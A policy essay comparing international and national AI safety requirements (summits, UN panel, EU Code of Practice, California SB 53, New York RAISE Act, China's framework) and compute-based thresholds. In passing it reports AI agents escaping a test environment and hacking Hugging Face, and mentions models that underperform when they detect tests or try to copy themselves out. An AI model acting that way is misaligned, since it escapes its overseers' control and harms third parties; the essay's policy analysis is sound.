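# International AI safety requirements that keep pace with AI capabilities

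## Background: what has been agreed so far, and why rules fall behind

International AI safety requirements are common duties that governments would place on companies in every country that build the most capable AI systems. The duties would become stricter as those systems reach defined levels of ability. As of December 2026, no binding worldwide scheme exists. So far there are declarations, company promises, a United Nations panel of scientists, and some national and regional laws. In September 2026, a group of national leaders also asked for an institution that would call states together when AI crosses certain levels of ability.

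The duties would fall on developers, meaning companies or other organizations that train frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best at the time.

### Norms, standards, requirements and thresholds

Diplomats often use "norm", "standard" and "requirement" loosely, but someone drafting a rule has to keep them apart. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, binding or not. A standard is a written specification of how to do or measure something, and it stays voluntary unless a law adopts it. A requirement is a specific duty on a developer or a state.

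In the United States, for example, testing a model before its release is mostly a norm. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let a federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate their models before deployment. An executive order of June 2026 also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order expressly states that it does not require a licence or permit, and a developer that declined the invitation would break no rule in it.

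Tanner and colleagues point out another gap in the order, which gives no purpose for those 30 days beyond deciding whether it covers the model. Officials get time with the model but no instructions on what to test. A technical standard would specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, and the scoring, so that two laboratories testing the same model reach the same result. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already has a study group working on AI benchmarks.

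Testing becomes a requirement when a law obliges the developer to do it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield sketches a strict version that he calls release gate regulation. Independent bodies would test the model, and if the results did not show that it was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests or safeguards before allowing its release.

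The other two terms describe when such duties begin. A capability milestone is a defined level of ability that AI systems may reach, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack unaided. A threshold is a milestone, or a measured value, that rule-makers have chosen to trigger requirements in a rule. For example, a rule with a threshold could be "A model that can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided may not go on sale until an independent laboratory has tested its safeguards." Without such a rule, AI can pass the milestone without triggering any requirements, which is roughly the situation worldwide today.

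### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast its rules do. Lawmakers write rules for current technology. They then negotiate, vote, give companies time to prepare and wait for standards bodies to fill in the technical detail. By the time the rules take effect, developers are selling different products. Each state must also ratify a treaty, and amending one often means repeating the whole process.

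The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, shows how long rules can take to apply. Tanner and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 the EU delayed the law's obligations for high-risk systems by another 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect that August. The UN scientific panel estimates that over the same period, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, an Indian Express article based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, described two-year-old laws with limited effect, bills that stalled without a vote and summits that were quickly forgotten.

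A rule can also stay in force after it has stopped tracking what its drafters cared about. Governments would rather regulate models by ability, Belfield writes, but they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. So they turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP, which can be known in advance. A common threshold in 2024 was 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold covered only later models trained with at least five times as much compute. This approach works as long as models become more able through more computing power. Belfield states this assumption openly and concedes that significant algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would weaken his case.

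The UN panel warns that governments need science to regulate AI well, but that firm findings may arrive only after the chance to use them has passed. This is a reason not to wait for clear evidence before making rules. Early rules will rest on guesses, some of them wrong, which is a reason to make them easy to correct.

Some of the lag, though, is a choice. On 4 September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gathered senior officials outside Brussels, and according to The Indian Express they left still asking whether tighter rules would cost Europe too much if other countries did not tighten theirs. Many governments are waiting to see what the United States and China do. Belfield could write in September 2024 that frontier regulation was government policy in the US, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order Belfield had in mind. A quicker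 way of amending rules would not have prevented that. A scheme that speeds up revision without securing governments' willingness to stay bound will still fail.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 governments present and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. Computer Weekly reported that they defined "frontier" AI as any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The UK Government summarised their shared concern as substantial risks from intentional misuse or unintended problems of control. The signatories only encouraged "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, as quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Multi-nation agreement seeks cooperation on development of 'frontier' AI tech*. This is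 the weakest form of norm, and it is not tied to any level of capability. The declaration was significant mainly because both the United States and China signed it.

The summits first took up thresholds six months later, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian Government, calls in general terms for closer cooperation and risk-based policy. The leaders also agreed on a network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test models. The UK Government said the network's members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor incidents. An annexed statement, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), says that policy needs a reliable and reproducible body of scientific evidence. The two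 Seoul texts that matter most for thresholds were separate, one from ministers and one from companies.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, is not on the list of signatories in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers named AI abilities that could pose severe risks, including giving non-state actors meaningful help to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also committed to working with companies, academics and civil society to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and to having proposals ready for the next summit, in France. They set no thresholds at Seoul, but this was the first time a large group of governments had said they would look for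 common ones.

The companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless mitigated, to publish how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not. This is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has a certain ability, the developer will either have a certain safeguard in place or stop work. But each company was to choose its own thresholds, with its home government contributing "as appropriate", so two developers could both keep the promise and stop at quite different points.

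Companies and governments were both due to deliver their halves by France's AI Action Summit in February 2025. Several companies had published their policies by then, but the governments had not delivered their half. MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) describes a closing declaration on the transparent and sustainable use of AI, backed by around 60 countries, including China and Germany, but not by the United States or Britain. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, which is close to saying that the summit had dropped the subject of Seoul. India, which hosted the next meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, named it the AI Impact Summit and gave most weight to adoption and access.

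Neither meeting left states with a common threshold. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron brokered in November 2026, offers a small piece of evidence that little of the Seoul work was carried forward through them. Its signatories list the efforts they are building on, including the company commitments from Seoul, a G7 meeting and a session of the UN Security Council, but not the 2025 summit, which France hosted, or the New Delhi meeting. The declaration commits its signatories to common evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, found no shared risk limits in it, two and a half years after ministers had promised to look for some.

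### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

While the summits lost focus, the UN General Assembly created two standing forums, following a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its political counterpart, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call the Dialogue the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society.

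The panel presented its first annual report there. Besides the estimate of how fast agents are improving, the report found that reliable methods of control lag behind, and that the United States and China hold about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. That restraint probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that otherwise disagree. It also means the panel will not propose a threshold unless its instructions change. The panel could still describe what AI can do at a given moment, which any threshold would need.

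The Dialogue is less secure than the panel, which has a three-year remit. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Six months of consultation before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later expert discussion without naming the participants. Some of them thought Geneva was the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talk there abstract. As a forum for setting requirements, the Dialogue has the advantage of universal membership, but at present it has no power to adopt anything.

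### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The gap became more obvious in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta revealed that some of their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were publicly asking for AI development to slow down, according to The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

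On 21 September Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, president of Finland, launched a one-page appeal at UN headquarters in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three demands, each addressed to someone different:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
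2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and look into founding an international institution that could write standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

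The Jakarta Post, in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), reported this as a demand for binding measures, but the text is softer. It uses the word "mandatory" once, in the demand addressed to companies. Only legislatures can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the signatories did not promise to ask their legislatures to do so.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed the Call at its launch. The countries included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so the endorsers span the usual geopolitical blocs. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent, and *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, also lists South Korea as absent. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States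 and China hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the biggest AI supercomputers, so even full agreement among the endorsers would cover only a small part of frontier development.

Countries that did not sign the declaration were not always opposed to it. *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (ChannelNews, 2026) suggested that France might prefer to launch its own text, and reported that Britain's prime minister wanted to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. China accepts a UN role in overseeing AI, while the United States rejects global governance of it (*Are global controls needed for AI?*, The Irish Times, 2026).

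Some countries did join later. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, reporting on a follow-up meeting of 28 October, counted nine more, with the United States and China still missing. It did not name the nine, so it is unclear from the report whether they include Britain, France, Japan, India or South Korea. On 9 November, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed France's own text, the Paris Call. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The signatories cite the Norwegian-Finnish appeal favourably as groundwork, but do not endorse it by doing so. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong, but it is not yet clear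 how anyone would enforce these promises.

The follow-up has so far mostly addressed the second demand. At the October meeting Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation. The scheme is practical and does not require agreement about thresholds.

Only the third demand is new, and the signatories left nearly all of it open. As Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the Call creates no agency, specifies no technical thresholds and sets up no mandatory testing regime. It also doesn't define a frontier model, specify who counts as a qualified evaluator, or explain what states would do once they had convened. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, added weight but no detail when he backed the idea the same day in almost the same words and welcomed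 a new brief from the UN panel on the loss of human control (WAM, 2026).

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the whole approach is a distraction. He told a news agency, in a report carried by cash.ch as *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years and that companies carry on in the meantime. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. He is right about how long it would take. Belfield, who favours an international agency, also expects the institutions he describes to take years or decades to build. Hacking laws seem to fit an episode like the Hugging Face breach, but they fit much less well when a model has gained a dangerous ability that nobody has yet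 used, which is the case the third demand covers. Governments could also enforce existing laws while they negotiate an agreement.

According to Anews, Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Verification on that model would be a large undertaking. Convening states would be a smaller task and may be the most achievable part of the Call, because governments that want quite different rules could still commit to meeting when AI reaches a given level of ability, without agreeing beforehand on what should happen then.

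Even so, somebody has to define the levels, test for them, report the result and have the authority to call the meeting, and each step takes time. Suppose the threshold is the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. A developer's tests show in March that its new model can do this, the developer reports it on release in May, and states meet within 60 days, in July. By then customers have had the model for two months, and a competitor may have one like it. Negotiators could require the report at the first positive test, in March, or they could set the threshold lower, at an ability that tends to come before the dangerous one. Lowering the threshold would give states more time, but some meetings would be about models that turn out to be harmless.

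## Deciding what the requirements must cover

Before states can promise to act when AI crosses a threshold, they have to agree on which dangers they are trying to prevent. They also have to decide what the duties are, who owes them and when in a model's life they begin. The EU, California, New York and China have each given partial answers that a worldwide scheme could borrow from.

### Which risks to include

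Most proposals start from four dangers. AI could help people without specialist training make biological or chemical weapons. It could carry out cyberattacks on a larger scale than human hackers could. People could lose the ability to direct a model or shut it down. AI could also take over much of AI research, so that more capable models arrive faster than anyone can test them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's binding duties. Its safety chapter, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess risks including weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using targeted persuasion or deception to change the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Automated AI research has no heading of its own and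 appears mainly in a list of abilities that can create risks. An international scheme should probably give it more weight, because a company whose models do its research could pass several milestones between scheduled reviews.

American states have defined the risks by the size of the harm. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law and a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological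 or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

These conditions exclude many attacks. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate attacks costing $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. An attack that a person directed step by step would also fall outside the cyberattack clause, however large it was. The European wording, "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", would probably cover both cases and is the better basis for a common text.

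Other documents cover a much wider range of subjects. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal to governments, lists mass unemployment and disinformation alongside engineered pandemics. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers both catastrophic risks and effects on employment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A broad agreement may attract more governments, but each added subject gives them more to disagree about.

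One way to choose which harms to cover is to ask whether a harm crosses borders or whether a race between states makes it worse. In either case, a government's own laws are not enough to protect its people. An engineered virus would spread into countries that had regulated AI strictly. A government that fears falling behind a rival will hesitate to slow automated research at home. All four dangers above meet at least one of these criteria.

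Deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video, are harder to classify. A fake video of a candidate can cross a border in seconds, so it passes a literal reading of the test. But the country where people watch it can do much on its own, for example by making platforms label or remove such material. China already has rules on labelling AI-generated content, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes. People can also make convincing deepfakes with models far behind the frontier, which duties on frontier developers would not cover.

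The case for leaving out job loss is less clear. Governments respond to it mainly with domestic tools such as benefits, taxes and retraining, but a country that slows automation may lose trade to one that does not, which is a race of the relevant kind. The stronger reason to leave job loss out is that testing a model for dangerous abilities and guarding it against theft would not save anyone's job. So the test needs a second part, which is whether the duties in the agreement would reduce the harm. Both deepfakes and job loss fail that part.

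Negotiators can leave a harm out of the safety rules and still address it elsewhere in the negotiations. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a UN roadmap with six annexes. Annex I would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories, baseline transparency rules and thresholds for disclosure. The UN scientific panel and national regulators would develop it together. A separate annex would cover elections and synthetic media, and another would cover access to computing power. Governments that care most about access would then have something to gain without adding to the list of risks that developers must test for.

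The plan has two weaknesses. Annex I covers measurement and disclosure, so it would not by itself oblige anyone to act on a bad result. The 24-month timetable also ends with a negotiated text going to the General Assembly, but Camelli and de Mooij describe the Global Dialogue as a non-negotiating format. States would have to change its mandate or negotiate elsewhere.

### When the duties begin

Rules that apply only when a model is released would miss earlier risks, although release is the easiest stage to regulate because everyone can see it. A company might finish training a model in January, use it internally to write code and run experiments, and not sell it until September, if at all. During those months a spy could steal the model, or the model could do damage on the company's own network or beyond it, or help build a more capable successor. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face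 in July 2026, for example, had escaped from a testing environment. Release-only rules would also give a company a reason to keep its most capable model to itself.

The gap arises in California's SB 53 because the law requires its main public report before or at deployment, and defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A model that only the developer's staff use does not trigger that report. California and New York partly make up for this by requiring large developers to explain publicly how they manage the risks of internal use, and to send the state a confidential summary of their assessments every three months. If a company starts using a new model the day after it files a summary, officials may not learn of it for three months. California also lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule, while in New York regulators have to agree to one.

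The EU Code starts earlier, with signatories promising to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they define by time, training compute or stage of development. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. But the full assessment and the report to the EU's AI Office are due before the model goes on the EU market, so a company may never file a report on a model it keeps in-house.

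Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, would have governments hear from developers before training even starts. The notice could give:

- the expected start and end dates and the training compute
- the kinds of data, including any biological sequences
- the ability the company expects the model to reach, and whether that comes close to a risk threshold
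- the location and owner of the computing cluster
- the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long

Officials could check these items against one another. If a company forecast a modest model but had booked an enormous cluster for five months, officials would have reason to ask why. Testing institutes could also arrange to have staff free when training ended.

Companies may object that disclosing dates and compute would reveal their costs and release plans to competitors, and that naming a cluster could attract attackers. Belfield proposes publishing some of the information and giving the sensitive parts only to trusted bodies such as the home government. He adds that companies already have all of this information, so the extra paperwork would be small compared with the cost of training. He also concedes that forecasts of a model's abilities can be wrong. This suggests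 that companies should only have to give notice before training, which takes little work, while testing and security should be required before any extensive internal use. If these were required only at release, they would not cover the months when only the company can see what the model does.

### Whom the duties bind

Existing laws apply mainly to a few large developers. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, and the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* also describes the chapter as relevant to a small number of providers. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. This threshold exempts start-ups from those duties, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier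 model before it has anything to sell. Such a laboratory would still have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. California's legislators noted in the act that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

Companies that rent out computing power have no safety duties under these laws. Including them would be useful because there are few of them, their buildings are hard to hide, and they can notice a very large training run even if the developer does not disclose it. However, they can usually see how much computing power a customer uses but not what it is for, and customers expect confidentiality. With Belfield's notice, officials would at least know which provider to ask.

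Open weights are the hardest form of release to regulate. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies, so duties have to apply before publication. The EU Code requires safeguards that suit the way a company plans to release its model, and mentions initially withholding the weights as one option.

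The Code also exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for a single company, since a thief could get the better model for free. But under an international scheme, if a developer in a country outside it published the weights of a highly capable model, every company inside could stop protecting its own less capable models. China's participation is especially important here. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Framework 2.0 covers open models much more extensively than the first version did because Chinese developers have released so many.

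Existing rules mostly leave out governments' own use of AI. California and New York both exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities and a state-backed research consortium. The EU Code applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so it does not cover a model that an army builds for its own use. Few governments would let foreigners inspect their military systems, and a scheme that required this would probably attract none of the states that matter most. States might still be able to adopt a narrower exemption that covers the military use of a model but not the model itself, so that a company selling to both civilian and military customers would have to test it. Under a broader exemption, a developer could avoid the rules by calling its project a defence contract.

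### What the duties require

The EU Code covers testing in more detail than any other duty. Companies must try to draw out everything a model can do, using at least the skill and tools that a likely attacker would have. They must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected the test. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. In California and New York, large developers choose their own thresholds, write and publish their own safety frameworks, and must then follow them. Neither state's act sets a minimum for how strict a framework must be. A bill in the New York State Senate would have regulators set minimum standards by July 2028.

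The Code also requires independent evaluators, unless a company's model is similar to or safer than one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. California and New York only require developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of the New York law required independent audits but the final one does not. Another bill in the New York State Senate would introduce yearly checks by an outside verifier.

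The Code requires companies to protect model weights against, at minimum, a team of about ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million, several months and no existing access to the company. Companies must also plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out, and for any other attackers they expect. The Code lets each company decide whether those other attackers include foreign intelligence services. An international text would have to be clearer on this point, although some of the governments negotiating it may themselves be trying to steal weights.

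The three laws differ on which incidents companies must report, even though incident reporting looks like the easiest duty to harmonise. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, the EU Code would give the company five days to report the theft. California and New York would not require a report, because both count a theft as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Governments should therefore agree to require reports of thefts and escapes that have not yet hurt anyone before they argue about whether the deadline should be 3 days or 15.

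No Western law in the comparison makes a company wait for an outside body to approve its model. Under the EU Code, the company judges whether the risks are acceptable and must hold back or withdraw the model if they are not. Regulators receive the full reasoning by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the regulators consider the company to be acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, they have also been able to intervene after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

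SB 53 gives no one the power to stop a model. New York bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. New York also sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

The sponsors of these state laws do not think the laws are enough. In September 2026 they asked the laboratories to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They said the limit was not a replacement for government action, which they expected to be too slow.

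China relies on guidance for frontier AI risks and has used binding rules for other issues. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026, while a comprehensive AI law was still a proposal from scholars. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version of the Framework a toolbox, not a new hard law. Version 2.0 adds graded risk levels and ways to update countermeasures, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), and recommends a national safety assessment system. AI Safety in China found that a revised Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI without adding legal requirements. It later reported that a state-backed testing institution had extended its benchmark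 to frontier risks, so the technical work is moving ahead of the law.

The table compares the texts as they stood in early December 2026. The RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (State of New York, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*). The table's entries for it follow the amended version, which the governor signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

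| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's Framework 2.0 and standards | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary route to meeting binding law | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | Guidance | Differs |
| Attention to catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **All** |
| Graded levels of risk | Company sets measurable tiers | Company sets thresholds | Company sets thresholds | Recommended | **All** |
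| Safety assessment | Detailed testing rules | Company's own method | Company's own method | Recommended | **All** |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | No binding duty | EU |
| Security of weights | Minimum opponent defined | Company describes its practices | Company describes its practices | No binding frontier duty | EU, California, New York |
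| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency guidelines that barely mention frontier risks | EU, California, New York |
| Internal use | Assessment throughout a model's life | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | No binding duty | EU, California, New York |
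| Power to halt or recall an unsafe model | Recall, under the AI Act | None | None on safety grounds in the duties above | None in the guidance | EU |
| Binding duties on computing providers | None | None | None | None | **None** |
| Binding duties on military systems | None | None | None | None | **None** |

The rows that all four share are the natural starting point for a common text. But they commit a company to very little, because it can grade its risks and assess its models and still decide for itself what level is too dangerous. In addition, the Chinese column contains only recommendations. An online essay, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 might help bring the United States back to negotiations. That is speculation, but such a law would also turn several of the recommendations into duties that other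 states could match.

### Graded requirements and red lines

All these texts use graded requirements, in which the duties grow with the risk. The alternative is a red line, a flat prohibition that applies to every developer whatever its safeguards. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, in operation and robustly enforced by the end of 2026. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the call when it launched on 22 September 2025. Three research and policy groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

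The organisers pointed to existing agreements on biological weapons and human cloning. The public can understand a prohibition, and companies cannot bargain over it one safeguard at a time. But a prohibition works best when the forbidden act is distinct, and many AI abilities grow gradually. Some also have both good and bad uses. A model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software can also help the operator repair them.

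The appeal named no specific lines. One of its organisers said that the exact wording had to be settled in negotiations, and that including a particular line might have made the whole project fail. The core team was unsure about the wording, and the organiser thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The team published examples separately, including bans on authorising AI to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that replicate themselves without human permission.

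Critics replied that without any lines the appeal was a request for good regulation, which almost anyone could sign. They thought that several of the examples had no clear point at which a regulator would act, and that signatories might later discover they had supported quite different policies. The organisers' side answered that a threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful, like the limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant, and that a technical body could work out the details and revise them. This is a fair defence of arbitrary thresholds, but it does not answer the critics, because the appeal offered governments no threshold to accept or reject.

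With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have reached no such agreement and will almost certainly miss the deadline. Neither the Norwegian-Finnish appeal nor the Paris Call contains a shared limit. Both co-chairs of the UN scientific panel signed the red lines appeal, but the panel makes no policy recommendations.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, combined the two approaches. An earlier statement from Beijing set out red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) added early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but once it passes them, the developer has to submit a safety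 case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or releases it. The scientists also wanted states to register models and report incidents, and suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

Suppose the red line is a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. The early warning might be a model that completes most of the steps but still needs a person for the rest. At that point, its developer would have to stop and make a safety case. But IDAIS also says the science needed to control such advanced systems does not yet exist. If so, a developer may be unable to make a convincing case, and governments that sign up to the graded rule may be agreeing to a halt until research catches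 up.

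## Choosing the milestones that trigger requirements

Graded requirements need a trigger, meaning a measurement that decides when a model moves from light duties to heavier ones. Developers whose models stay below the trigger owe nothing extra, so a badly chosen trigger can undo a well-drafted set of duties. A good one has five properties:

- It tracks danger, so that the models above it really are the more dangerous ones.
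- Developers can measure it early, ideally before training ends.
- It is hard to game, meaning that a developer cannot change the number without changing what the model can do.
- Outsiders can check it.
- It means the same in every country.

It is hard to have all five at once. Officials can learn the size of a training run before it starts, but they can't tell from its size whether the finished model could help someone make a virus. A test that measures something close to the real danger usually can't be run until the model exists.

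### Training compute

Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments the model learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete this training run in 26 days.

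The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Ten thousand chips would need about 29 days to reach the European threshold and 290 days to reach the American one.

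Compute is the earliest trigger available, and outsiders can check it against chip purchases and electricity use. But a fixed compute threshold gets weaker every year, as developers learn to produce the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when lawmakers set the threshold at that level would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. The later model would be just as dangerous, but the rule would not cover it.

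The usual long-run estimate of software progress is threefold a year. It is based on language models trained up to about 2023, and progress since then has probably been faster. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it uses to separate gains due to more compute from those due to better software. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). That figure includes both kinds of gain, so it can't be converted directly into a new yearly rate for software. The table therefore shows a sixfold rate as well as the usual threefold one.

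| Years after lawmakers draw the line | FLOP needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | FLOP needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

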